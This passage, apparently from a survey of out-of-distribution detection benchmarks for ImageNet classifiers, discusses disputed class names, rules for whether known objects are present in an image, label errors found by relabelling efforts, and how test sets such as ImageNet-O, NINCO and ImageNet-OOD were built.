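Experts and lay people often use the same name for different sets of animals. According to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, the class "weasel" corresponds to a broad everyday category rather than a particular species. Someone who uses the word for much of the weasel family would find fewer mistakes in the class than the reviewers did.

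The definitions above can miss disputes over a class with only one keyword, because a single keyword, such as "weasel", can have several readings. They can handle these disputes if W_c lists the accepted readings of a class instead of its keywords, though deciding which readings to list is harder. With both readings listed, an animal that is a weasel in everyday speech but not to a zoologist would be a disputed case.

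Bitterwolf and colleagues accept any of a class's keywords, but only in its dictionary sense, so they do not accept every popular usage. Many lay people would call an elephant seal a sea lion, and some of the crowd workers who checked ImageNet may have done so too. If many elephant seals got into the training images that way, accepting elephant seals is about as excusable in a detector as accepting Sumatran orangutans. The criterion still treats the two differently, because the dictionary sense of "orangutan" includes Sumatran orangutans, while that of "sea lion" excludes elephant seals.

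It seems reasonable that the rule doesn't count every common mistake as a meaning of a class name. If it did, very few animals would be safe to use as unknown classes. But this makes the rule only partly fair to detectors, because it accounts for variation among the official names of a class but not for errors that lay workers made when they applied those names.

Applying the strict meanings also takes expertise. For species, Bitterwolf and colleagues mostly rely on iNaturalist, a website where people share and identify wildlife photographs, and they generally trust its labels. The known classes are harder to check. The relabelled data in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* cover only 625 of the 1,000 classes, because even trained non-experts find most wildlife too hard to label. When Volkov and colleagues later covered all 1,000 classes, they confirmed the species of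 one snake by tracing its photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Few people would do this for every image in a test set. If nobody can tell which species a photograph shows, a builder may have to leave it out even when the meaning of the name is clear.

### What to do with disputed images

Under the non-permissive criterion, a disputed image isn't OOD, but it doesn't have to count as ID. It could be left out of the test. The ten images from the first section show how much this choice matters. The Sumatran orangutan scored 0.80 in the original table. Suppose a second detector gives it only 0.25 but agrees with the first on the other nine images.

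| Policy for the orangutan | FPR@95, score 0.80 | FPR@95, score 0.25 | AUROC, score 0.80 | AUROC, score 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as OOD | 50% | 25% | 83% | 96% |
| Count as ID | 33% | 67% | 95% | 86% |
| Leave out | 33% | 33% | 94% | 94% |

If the orangutan counts as OOD, the detector that gives it a low score looks much better, but the ranking reverses if it counts as ID. Leaving the image out produces a tie, which seems right because the detectors disagree only about this image, and there is no agreement on whether it is ID or OOD.

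The fairness argument shows only that a detector shouldn't lose points for accepting a disputed image. If the image counted as ID, detectors could lose points for rejecting it. That could be unfair when a classifier was trained mostly on Bornean orangutans, because its detector might have good reason to reject a Sumatran one. To justify counting the image as ID, one would need to know that the training images included plenty like it.

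Bitterwolf and colleagues exclude disputed images from NINCO, and they did the same when checking older OOD test sets. They searched samples of 400 images from those sets for known objects. If an image fit some keywords of a class but not all, they counted it neither as an error in the test set nor as a valid OOD image. They did this to be fair to the people who had built the test sets, since labelling a Sumatran orangutan as "unknown", for example, is not an obvious mistake.

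The audit also gives a rough idea of how common such images are. Unclear images were most common in a test set drawn from Places, a collection of scene photographs, where they made up 6.7%, or about 27 of the 400 images. That figure is an upper limit for disputes over names, because it also includes images whose contents were hard to see.

Even a small share of unclear images can affect the results. Only about 150 of the 400 Places images were clearly OOD, so counting the unclear ones as OOD would make them about 15% of the OOD set. If a detector accepted 30% of the clear OOD images and 80% of the unclear ones, including the unclear ones would raise its FPR@95 from 30% to about 38%.

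Counting the same 27 images as ID would change FPR@95 much less, because adding them to the 50,000 validation images that determine the threshold would barely move it. The ID policy had a large effect in the ten-image example only because there were so few ID images. On ImageNet, counting a small number of disputed images as ID gives almost the same FPR@95 as leaving them out, so the main decision is whether to count them as OOD.

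Excluding disputed images could make a test too easy, because they lie near the edges of the known classes, where one would expect detectors to struggle. This is not a great worry here, because an image can be hard without being disputed. For example, Galápagos fur seals do not fit any keyword for the sea lion class, so NINCO includes them, and the detector with the best average result on NINCO accepted 98% of them as known.

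Leaving out images is a greater loss when nobody could tell whether they showed a known object. Bitterwolf and colleagues exclude these too, and many of them are probably hard for detectors for the same reasons they are hard for people. A detector in use will still receive such images, along with photographs of Sumatran orangutans, and good results on NINCO don't show how it will handle them.

One remedy is to keep the disputed images but report them separately. The report could give the share that a detector accepts without treating a high or low figure as a success. The annotation tool of Volkov and colleagues has a "Not sure" button that lets an annotator mark an object, suggest possible classes and leave it for later review. An OOD test set could similarly record which keywords each disputed image fits. Anyone with a definite reading of the class name, such as the conservation group counting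 Bornean orangutans, could then count each image as in-distribution or OOD.

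## Known objects in the background: what must be absent from the image

It is unclear whether a photograph of an unknown animal with oranges behind it is ID or OOD, even when everyone agrees on what "orange" means, because that agreement doesn't settle where in the image an orange may appear. Suppose a Sumatran orangutan sits far behind a giraffe. Under the permissive criterion, the photograph can count as OOD wherever the orangutan sits, because one of the orangutan class's names doesn't fit a Sumatran orangutan. Under the non-permissive criterion, the answer depends on whether an object that far back counts.

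### Three rules for object presence

A test-set builder can choose between at least three rules:

- Main-object rule: the image is ID if its main object belongs to a known class.
- Any-object rule: the image is ID if any object in it belongs to a known class, however small or far away.
- First-viewing rule: the image is ID if a known class is among the objects that people notice when they first see it.

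Bitterwolf and colleagues follow the any-object rule, under which an OOD image must contain no known class, "not even in the background". Researchers who work on multi-label classifiers, which can assign several labels to one image, also use this rule. In *YolOOD*, Zolfi, Amit and colleagues (2022) count an image as OOD only if none of its objects is in-distribution. Volkov and colleagues wrote the first-viewing rule for labelling ImageNet rather than for testing detectors.

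The any-object rule counts an image as OOD only if none of its objects belongs to a known class. Such an image is also OOD under the rules that check only the main object or only the objects people notice at first. If people always notice the main object at first, an image that is OOD when all the noticed objects are checked is also OOD when only the main object is checked. The any-object rule is therefore the cautious choice for an OOD test set, much as the non-permissive criterion is for names.

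Under the main-object rule, people often disagree about which object is the main one. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph from the "computer mouse" class that also contains at least 11 other known classes, including a printer, a desk and an iPod. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, annotators chose the main object in 2,156 validation images with several known objects. In 650 of them, most annotators chose something other than the ImageNet label. The class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, was one source of disagreement because its pictures often show a more prominent military uniform.

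An object's size doesn't determine whether it stands out. Volkov and colleagues marked objects as "dominant" if a person notices them immediately. They marked a small hockey puck but not a doormat that fills most of its picture. Classifiers don't always name the largest object either. On images with several labels, the most accurate classifier in their tests, EVA-02, named the largest object 59% of the time and some known object 91% of the time.

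The way ImageNet was built also supports the any-object rule. The workers who checked the images were told to ignore other objects, so a picture could enter a class even if the labelled object was not the main one. Classifiers were therefore trained on many pictures in which the known object is minor. A test set that follows the main-object rule could penalise a detector for accepting such pictures.

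### Categorical and incidental contamination

Known objects get into OOD test sets in two ways, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical and incidental contamination. In categorical contamination, a whole class in the test set is the same as a known class or a kind of it. For example, a test set drawn from Places includes the class "hayfield", although "hay" is a known class. In incidental contamination, the class itself is unknown but a particular image also shows a known object. For example, a picture of the sky may include a plane, or a picture of a table knife may include a plate.

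Textures, a dataset that sorts images by pattern, has a "striped" class whose images often show zebras. This is incidental contamination too, since many striped things are not zebras. But the zebra is the striped object itself, not part of the background, so the picture is ID even under the main-object rule.

A builder can often find categorical contamination by comparing lists of class names, and can fix it by deleting the class. Finding incidental contamination requires looking at every image. The distinction isn't always clear. "Underwater", another class from Places, doesn't correspond to any ImageNet-1k class, but most of its images show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are both known classes, so deleting it may be easier than cleaning it. In some existing test sets, more than half of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled showed a known class.

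The three rules agree about hayfields and zebras but not about everything else:

| Photograph | Main-object rule | Any-object rule | First-viewing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayfield | ID | ID | ID |
| Zebra in the class "striped" | ID | ID | ID |
| Small plane in a wide sky | OOD, if the sky is the main object | ID | ID, if people notice the plane |
| Flying fox in front of oranges | OOD | ID | ID, if people notice the oranges |
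| Giraffe, with a sock visible only after zooming in | OOD | ID | OOD |

### The flying fox and the oranges

Bitterwolf and colleagues gave two classifiers a photograph of oranges and a flying fox, a large fruit bat. ImageNet-1k has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. Each classifier had an MSP detector that accepted an image as in-distribution if the classifier's confidence in its top class was at least 38%. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and was confident enough for its detector to accept the photograph. An older network, a ResNet-50, labelled it "squirrel monkey" with less than 38% confidence, so its detector rejected the photograph.

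If the photograph is in the OOD set, the vision transformer's detector is counted as wrong and the ResNet-50's as right. Bitterwolf and colleagues regard this as unfair because it penalises the better classifier for correctly recognising a known object and rewards the weaker one for failing to recognise anything. They add that such images are a problem even if every current classifier overlooks the known object, because a future classifier may find it and be marked wrong.

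A supporter of the main-object rule could reply that the vision transformer missed the most important thing in the picture. The label "orange" is true but would not help anyone who wanted to know about the bat. Under that rule, rejecting the photograph is correct, although the ResNet-50's detector rejected it for a poor reason.

Failure detection, which counts an image as OOD if the classifier gets it wrong, gives a third result. If "orange" counts as a correct label, both detectors were right, since one accepted a correct answer and the other rejected a wrong one. But failure detection still requires someone to decide whether naming a background object is correct.

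For a general test set, the simplest solution is to leave the photograph out, as with disputed images.

### Fruit sorters, animal monitors and the opposite rule

A system with a definite purpose can be less cautious. A fruit sorter has to find oranges, so it should accept the photograph as long as it labels the fruit correctly. An animal monitor that looks for new species should flag the flying fox, whatever is behind it. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) likewise hold in *GL-MCM* that whether an image with both known and unknown objects counts as out-of-distribution depends on the task and the user.

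The conflict arises partly because ImageNet-1k mixes animals, fruit, furniture and clothes in one list. If the monitor's label set contained only animals, oranges would not be a known class and the photograph would be OOD even under the any-object rule. The conflict would return if the flying fox were next to a known animal.

Miyai and colleagues' method has a setting for this choice. It uses CLIP, which compares pictures with written class names, and adds two scores:

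S = S_global + λ S_local

S_global is computed from the features of the whole image, and S_local is the best match between any class name and any of the image's 14 × 14 regions. A small weight λ favours images with a dominant known object, while a large λ also favours images where the known object occupies only one part.

With ImageNet-1k as the known data, the global score had an average FPR@95 of 42.7%, far better than the local score's 73.6%. Miyai and colleagues also built a test from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in which every ID image contains one known class and at least one unknown class. The local score did better on this test, with 65.3% against the global score's 74.0%. Combining the scores gave the best average in both tests, with λ = 0.5 for ImageNet-1k and λ = 1 for MS-COCO. Scoring the whole image therefore seems to apply something close to the main-object rule,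 even if nobody chose that rule.

For the monitor, the natural rule may be the opposite of the any-object rule, so that an image is OOD if it contains any unknown object. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Building One-class Detector for Anything*, argue for finding images that mix known and unknown objects, such as a dog on a chair when only dogs are known. Otherwise, the known object can hide the unknown one. A system that flags the image can pass it on for further processing.

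Ge and colleagues tried this on ImageNet photographs with several objects. Scores for the whole image barely separated mixed images from unmixed ones, with AUROCs close to 50%. They then used an object detector to draw boxes around the objects, gave each box b an OOD score S_b, and took the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the image:

g(x) = max_b S_b − min_b S_b

When dogs were the known class, the best box-based scores separated mixed images from dog-only images with an AUROC of 69%, and mixed images from images without dogs with an AUROC of 96%. With birds, the AUROCs were 88% and 98%. Looking at objects separately clearly helps, but an AUROC of 69% still leaves many errors.

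The opposite rule, that any unknown object makes an image OOD, is hard to use for ImageNet-1k as a whole because almost every photograph contains something outside the 1,000 classes. Miyai and colleagues point out that most pictures in the "stretcher" class also show people, and the label set's only classes of people are baseball player, groom and scuba diver. A patient would therefore make a normal picture of a stretcher OOD. It is also unclear whether things like a wall, a sleeve or a cloud would count as unknown objects. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the object detector a short list of names to look for. That is reasonable when the label set is narrow and the likely unknown objects are known in advance, but ImageNet-1k meets neither condition.

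Another solution is to judge individual objects rather than whole images. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) contrasts tests that treat entire images as OOD with the task of marking unusual objects inside a street scene. A monitor that worked this way could accept the known animal and flag the flying fox beside it. This could suit even a fruit sorter, if the machine should stop when a bat appears among the oranges.

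### Relabelling every validation image

The any-object rule requires finding all the known objects, and ReImageNet shows how difficult that is. For ReImageNet, published in August 2026, Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images and drew boxes around the objects.

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, who labelled the images. Some knew a lot about geology, dogs or cars, but none was a professional expert in the subjects of the images. To avoid remembering 1,000 classes at once, they worked through 97 groups of related classes. Before labelling each group, they studied the images, looked up unfamiliar things and wrote working definitions. Volkov and colleagues sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to check whether their labels agreed.

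To help the annotators, an object detector proposed up to five boxes per image, and a version of CLIP listed its 20 most likely classes with example pictures. The annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. If they found no known class, they chose "None of ImageNet classes", but they were supposed to choose "Not sure" if they had any doubt.

At first, the annotators had to label every visible object. They soon found objects only a few dozen pixels across, such as the wheels of a minivan in a picture of a balloon, or a sock in a picture of a fountain. People could recognise these only by zooming in and using the surroundings as a clue. The labels depended on how hard each annotator had looked, so Volkov and colleagues changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing. They say the resulting labels include at least everything a person notices within five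 seconds.

This is a sensible standard for labels, but it isn't enough to show that an image contains no known class. A person who looks at a photograph for five seconds may miss a sock that a classifier detects. A dataset builder who follows the any-object rule therefore needs to search more thoroughly than the ReImageNet annotators did, and even then can't be certain that every known class is absent.

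The annotators are now making a second pass to check their work against the final guidelines, with suggestions from multimodal large language models. The idea came from *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, where annotators reviewed difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of these cases, they replaced their label with the model's or added the model's to it. They kept their own label in the rest, so the model can help annotators but not replace them. Volkov and colleagues expect only small changes from the second pass.

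### Wrong, multiple and missing labels

Several labels are valid for 33.3% of the images, and 3.8% show no ImageNet-1k class. The original label turned out to be wrong for 6,036 images (12.1%), including 2,763 with one valid label, 1,387 with several, and all 1,886 with none.

The 1,886 images without a known class matter most for OOD detection, because standard tests count the whole validation set as ID. At a 95% acceptance rate, a detector may reject 2,500 of the 50,000 images. If it correctly rejects all 1,886, it can reject only 614 of the 48,114 images that do show a known class, and so has to accept 98.7% of them. Its threshold will be lower than it should be, and more OOD images will pass. A detector that wrongly accepts all 1,886 can reject 2,500 of the others. The labelling errors thus penalise the better detector even if the OOD set is perfectly clean. (Some of these images have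 since become OOD data themselves, in Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues' *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026).)

The 33.3% is well above earlier estimates. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used six models to propose labels for the full validation set. Where every model agreed with the original label they kept it, and five people rated the proposals for each of the other 24,889 images. For an earlier set of labels by Shankar and colleagues, as *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes it, three experts reviewed the predictions of 70 models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) instead used an algorithm to pick out images that probably had wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues compare the results:

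| Relabelling effort | Validation images | Share with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* | 5,440 | 11.0% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% |

These percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The 11.0% comes from images an algorithm had flagged, so it may not represent the whole set. Beyer and colleagues' figure is probably too low, because nobody looked for more objects in the half of the images where the models agreed. The ReImageNet figure is probably too high for the first-viewing rule. Volkov and colleagues attribute that figure to their original attempt to label everything, so some of the labels follow the older, stricter instructions.

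An image with several labels doesn't always show several objects. A cardigan may be labeled both "cardigan" and "wool", since wool is also an ImageNet-1k class. Of the 16,666 images with several labels, 912 have no second object with its own label. Materials also create odd results under the any-object rule, since an unknown animal lying on a wool blanket would be ID.

Estimates of how many images lack a valid label also vary. Beyer and colleagues left 3,163 images, or 6.3%, without any label, but the raters may just have been unsure about some of these. Relying on crowd workers can also lead to an undercount. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they tended to choose a new label when experts agreed that neither of the two options was right. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier relabelling efforts and found that more than one had covered about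 57% of the validation images, but the labels matched for only 33% of the full set.

### Toys, reflections and revised definitions

The annotators also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun, and whether an object in a mirror is in the image. Volkov and colleagues count both toy guns and reflected objects, but mark them with attributes. A toy, drawing or sculpture gets the normal class label plus the attribute "rendition". An object reflected in a mirror or on water gets the attribute "reflection", even if the object itself is outside the picture. For example, they label a television in a barbershop photograph that is visible only in the mirror.

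One reason to treat renditions as known classes is that ImageNet-1k includes "triceratops", and every picture of a triceratops is a rendition because no photograph of a living one can exist. Doing so also agrees with new-class detection, which counts a sketch of a whippet as ID. But someone monitoring wildlife would not accept a stuffed toy zebra as a zebra. Volkov and colleagues' attributes let users decide whether renditions count. Renditions are also harder to classify. On images with a single label, accuracy was 1.3 to 9.8 percentage points lower for renditions than overall, depending on the model.

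When a class name didn't match its images, Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename the class rather than discard the images. They also allowed for overlapping classes. "Laptop" and "notebook" count as equivalent, and an image labelled "agaric" is automatically labelled "mushroom" too, since every agaric is a mushroom. A picture of a keyboard with its space bar gets both labels because both are known classes.

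Redefining a class can change which images count as OOD. According to Kisel and colleagues, every validation image in the "canoe" class shows a kayak, while the training images show mostly canoes, with some kayaks and other boats. Under a definition based only on the validation images, a photograph of a canoe would be OOD for a classifier that had learned the class mainly from canoes.

Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and list other limits. The annotators all come from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia, and may have misunderstood objects from outside Europe, such as the abaya, a loose robe. They are not wildlife experts, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. A mistake in a shared definition affects every image of that class. The photographs date from 2012 and may not show what some objects look like today.

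ReImageNet is also limited for OOD detection because it has boxes only for known objects. An evaluator can use them to find images with several known classes or to study small and dominant objects separately. But the boxes don't show whether an unknown object is also present, so an evaluator can't use them to apply the opposite rule, that unknown objects must be absent.

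## Subclasses, sibling classes and lookalikes

Checking every image for every known object takes a long time, so most people who build an OOD test set for ImageNet-1k start by choosing whole classes that seem to be unknown. The full ImageNet is a convenient source because it has about 20,000 classes outside ImageNet-1k and its photographs were collected the same way. But a class outside the label set can still overlap with one of the known classes.

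### How an unknown class can relate to a known one

The table shows six such relations, with the Sumatran orangutan added at the end. It follows the any-object rule.

| Relation | Candidate class | Known class | Permissive criterion | Non-permissive criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass | Rainbow lorikeet | Lorikeet | Not OOD | Not OOD |
| Parent class | Frozen dessert | Ice cream | Depends on the image | Depends on the image |
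| Sibling class | Food processor | Microwave | OOD | OOD |
| Overlap that WordNet's tree misses | Herbivore | Cattle | Depends on the image | Depends on the image |
| Visual lookalike | Viola | Violin | OOD, if it really is a viola | OOD, if it really is a viola |
| Co-occurring object | Aqualung | Scuba diver | Not OOD, if a diver is wearing it | Not OOD, if a diver is wearing it |
| Subclass of one name, sibling of another | Sumatran orangutan | Orangutan, *Pongo pygmaeus* | OOD | Not OOD |

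A photograph of a frozen dessert may show ice cream, which is a known class, or sorbet, which isn't, so the whole class can't be labelled in-distribution or out-of-distribution. The same problem is harder to spot with "herbivore" because, as Yang and colleagues point out in *ImageNet-OOD*, WordNet doesn't list it as an ancestor of "cattle", although cattle are herbivores. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite "police dog", a class that is neither a parent nor a child of any other dog class but whose images mostly show German shepherds, a known breed.

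A viola is larger than a violin, but people can hardly tell them apart unless they see them side by side, so some pictures labelled "viola" probably show violins. The known class, violin, is also called "fiddle", a word that some people use for any instrument of the violin family. If the class is read that way, even a picture of a real viola is disputed. An aqualung is a breathing apparatus, but nearly every picture of one also shows the diver.

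The two criteria disagree only in the last row, because a Sumatran orangutan is a kind of "orangutan" but only a sibling of *Pongo pygmaeus*. In the other rows, the difficulty is telling which relation holds, and a careless builder can get that wrong under either criterion.

### Why removing the 1,000 known classes is not enough

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. To their knowledge, it was the first OOD test set made for ImageNet classifiers. Earlier tests used textures, scenes or synthetic blobs, and a detector could recognise some of these from local image statistics alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted unknown classes that resemble known ones, such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* for a classifier trained to recognise triceratops.

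"Natural Adversarial Examples" built the ImageNet-O dataset by deleting the images of the 1,000 known classes from the full ImageNet and running a ResNet-50 on the rest. The paper kept the images that the model assigned to a known class with high confidence. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then chose 2,000 clear images by hand.

Deleting the known classes removes "dough" but leaves its subclass "pastry dough", which Yang and colleagues found in ImageNet-O. Bitterwolf and colleagues list "pickle" and "analytical balance", although the known classes include "cucumber" and "scale".

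Keeping only high-confidence images probably makes this worse, because a good classifier should be confident when a picture shows a known object. Suppose that 5% of the candidate images show one, and that the ResNet-50 is confident on 60% of those but on only 5% of the others. Then 7.75% of the candidates pass the filter, and 39% of those show a known object. The students have to remove these images when they make their selection.

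The original ImageNet-O test also used only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes as known classes. When researchers use ImageNet-O with all 1,000, an image that shows none of the 200 may still show one of the other 800.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, object that ImageNet-O is biased against the network that selected it. They tested 525 classifiers on it, and all the others did better than the ResNet-50. Their own benchmark, C-OOD, chooses test classes separately for each classifier, after removing much more than the 1,000 known classes:

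- parents and children of known classes, such as "bear", because "brown bear" is known;
- classes that form one object with a known class or are part of it, as with pool balls and pool tables;
- duplicates, such as "hen", which ImageNet contains twice under different identifiers;
- classes with fewer than 200 images.

For each remaining class y, they use 150 images to estimate how hard it is for a classifier with confidence score κ:

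s(y) = (1/150) Σ κ(x), summed over the 150 images x

A high average means the classifier tends to mistake the class for something it knows. Galil and colleagues sort the classes by s(y), form groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes and pick eleven groups, from the easiest to the hardest. They then test the classifier on 50 other images per class. In the hardest group, all the classifiers perform close to chance.

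C-OOD's rules do much more than subtract the known classes, but they still miss some overlaps. Bitterwolf and colleagues found "orange tree" in the benchmark, although "orange" is a known class. Yang and colleagues found "basin", whose pictures of water often look exactly like those in the known class "lakeside". Sorting classes by confidence should push such overlaps towards the hardest groups, for the same reason as in ImageNet-O. Some of the near-chance performance in those groups may therefore come from classifiers that correctly recognise oranges and lakesides.

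### Distance in the WordNet tree

One way to grade unknown classes without running a classifier is to count the steps between two classes in WordNet's tree. A parent or child is one step away, and a sibling is two, up to the shared parent and down again. A rule that selects the nearest unknown classes will therefore select parents and children before siblings.

Something similar happened in zero-shot recognition, where a system has to name classes it never saw in training. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) examined a standard group of test classes called "2-hops", meaning two steps from the training classes. The group actually consisted of the 1,589 classes directly connected to a training class.

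Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, used the tree for their Semantic Shift Benchmark. They started from a version of the full ImageNet that leaves out small classes and has about 11,000. For each class u outside ImageNet-1k, they added up the distances to all the known classes k:

D(u) = Σ_k d(u, k), over all 1,000 known classes

The classes were sorted by D, and 1,000 were selected for an "Easy" set and 1,000 for a "Hard" set, with 50 images per class. The Hard classes have smaller values of D.

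The Easy and Hard sets do differ in difficulty. With a ResNet-50 and the MaxLogit score, AUROC fell from 78.7% on the Easy set to 72.8% on the Hard set. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

But D is the sum of a class's distances to all the known classes, so one very close relative hardly affects it. A class that is one step from a known class and 20 steps from each of the other 999 has a total of 19,981. A class with no known class nearer than four steps, but an average distance of 14, has a total of 14,000. By this measure the second class is "harder", although the first is a parent or child of a known class and may not be unknown at all.

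The published procedure has no step that removes parents and children of the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the rainbow lorikeet in the benchmark, and they found known objects more often in the Easy set than in the Hard one. If a large D kept a class safely away from the known ones, one would expect the opposite.

### How Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues also started from the processed version of ImageNet, but they tried to remove every ambiguous class. Their appendix describes the following steps:

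1. They deleted the 1,000 known classes together with all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet. This removes "frozen dessert" and "pastry dough".
2. They deleted everything below "organism", because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones such as "herbivore". This left 5,074 classes.
3. Comparing each of these with every known class would have taken 5,074,000 comparisons. They kept only the classes that share a direct parent with a known class, which left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs.
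4. They looked at example images for each pair and selected 1,000 classes that they could clearly distinguish from their known siblings.
5. They deleted classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as unusual members of a known class. They call this the most general decision boundary, and the next part of this section explains it.
6. They examined the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet-1k's validation images, as measured by a ResNet-50's features, and deleted the classes and images that looked the same. "Aqualung" went at this stage.

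The result has 637 classes and 31,807 images. In the main text, the decision boundary comes before manual selection. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours selecting classes and six hours on the final review.

Step 3 saves a lot of work, but it assumes that classes in different parts of the tree are rarely confused. Aqualungs and scuba divers are a counterexample, which Yang and colleagues found only because the ResNet-50 placed their images close together. The procedure could miss a lookalike from a distant branch if its images were not among the 1,000 closest.

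The last step also seems to have removed few individual images from the classes that stayed. The main text mentions a random selection of 50 images, and 637 classes with 50 images each would make 31,850, only 43 more than the final total. Most of the cleaning therefore seems to have consisted of removing whole classes, which does little about incidental contamination.

The published list doesn't follow the organism rule completely. It has no animals, but it includes astronauts, nurses, referees and several other kinds of people, all of whom WordNet places under "organism".

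### Is a cat a new class or an unusual dog?

Yang and colleagues explain the decision boundary with a classifier that knows only "dog" and "vehicle". A cat is a new class by name, but the classifier can separate its training images by learning "animal" and "vehicle", since nothing in them requires it to learn how dogs differ from other animals. For such a classifier, a cat is an animal that looks a little different from the ones in training, much as a sketch of a dog is still a dog. Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift".

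One rule widens each known class by moving up WordNet's tree, stopping just before the wider class would include a second known class. "Dog" becomes something like "animal", which covers cats, so "cat" can't be in the test set.

Suppose the label set also includes "fox". The classifier now has to learn to tell dogs from foxes. The rule can't widen "dog" even to "canine", because that would cover foxes too, so cats are an unknown class again. In ImageNet-1k, "microwave" and "toaster" are both known kitchen appliances, so the rule doesn't widen "microwave", and "food processor" stays in ImageNet-OOD.

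The rule in effect adds a reading to each class. If "dog" can mean only dogs, a cat is OOD under both criteria. If "dog" can also mean "animal", the cat falls outside one reading and inside the other, which makes it a disputed image. The non-permissive criterion then requires removing it, although the extra reading comes from a guess about what the classifier learned, not from a dictionary.

Li and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, described earlier, shows that the worry is realistic. But WordNet is only a rough guide to what a network learns. A network could separate dogs from vehicles by detecting fur, in which case it would group cats with dogs but wouldn't group lizards with them. It could also learn a good deal about dogs that the task didn't require. The rule makes for a fairer test of the detector, but it excludes the cat, which someone who wants the system to find new categories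 would still want flagged.

### A test set without animals and one full of them

Bitterwolf and colleagues worried about the same overlaps as Yang and colleagues but made nearly the opposite decision about animals and plants. Of NINCO's 64 classes, 35 come from Species, a dataset of organisms built from iNaturalist photographs, and two more come directly from iNaturalist. NINCO includes caracals, tapirs, cuttlefish and false killer whales, none of which could be in ImageNet-OOD.

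The two groups don't necessarily disagree about whether a tapir is a known class. Yang and colleagues were selecting from thousands of classes, and they left organisms out because WordNet's relations between organisms are unreliable. Bitterwolf and colleagues used iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia instead, then inspected every image. That is practical for 5,879 images but would be very slow for a set the size of ImageNet-OOD.

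Each group also has a reason to distrust the other's source of images. Bitterwolf and colleagues took only one class, bagpipes, from the full ImageNet, because choosing ImageNet classes by name had repeatedly let in known objects. They conclude that building a clean and challenging test set requires checking the images by hand. Yang and colleagues argue that photographs from elsewhere may differ from ImageNet's in style as well as content, so a detector could score well by picking up on the style.

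Both concerns are reasonable, and neither test set addresses both. ImageNet-OOD keeps the photographic style similar, but it doesn't test how a detector handles unfamiliar animals. That is a serious gap, because more than 100 of ImageNet-1k's classes are dogs. NINCO includes animals, but it has a tenth as many classes as ImageNet-OOD, and its makers chose them partly for their difficulty.

A few classes, such as staplers and fire extinguishers, are in both sets. These are easy cases for either method because they are distinct objects with unambiguous names.

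### Fur seals, donuts and the case for near siblings

NINCO's hardest classes are mostly close relatives or lookalikes of known ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues report FPR@95 for each class with the Mahalanobis score on two networks, a vision transformer (ViT) and a ConvNeXt, a newer kind of convolutional network:

| Unknown class | Known class it resembles | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% | 100% |
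| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% | 87% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% | 77% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% | 83% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% | 75% |

Changing the score didn't help the ViT much with the fur seals. ViM, the best of the eleven scores on that network, still accepted 76% of them. Visible ears distinguish sea lions from elephant seals but not from fur seals, which also have them.

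The photographs contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions, at least for a network trained to distinguish them. Bitterwolf and colleagues also gave the images to a ViT that classifies all the classes of the full ImageNet, including "fur seal". It chose "fur seal" for 92% of them and "sea lion" for only 6%.

That doesn't show that a detector should have found it. The larger classifier was trained with labelled examples to separate fur seals from sea lions, but a classifier trained on ImageNet-1k's labels was not. Its "sea lion" class covers several species, so it has to ignore many differences between them, and it may treat a fur seal as one more variety of sea lion.

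To make such a test fair, Vaze and colleagues prefer label sets in which all the classes differ along one clear dimension, such as species of bird or models of aircraft. A classifier trained on 100 bird species has plenty of evidence about how much two species usually differ, so it is reasonable to expect it to detect a new one. A classifier trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks has much less evidence about what makes a bee or a porcupine a new class. *The Semantic Shift Benchmark* (2022), by the same group, criticizes most benchmarks for not considering how the training classes define what counts as new.

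Unknown bird species are graded by 312 labelled attributes, such as the shape of the bill or the colour of the breast. With MaxLogit, AUROC was 88.3% for the species least like the known ones and 79.3% for the rest, which is still far better than chance (50%). *SphOR* (2025) uses the same bird, car and aircraft datasets, and *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) grades unknown classes by similarity in a collection of 10,000 categories from iNaturalist.

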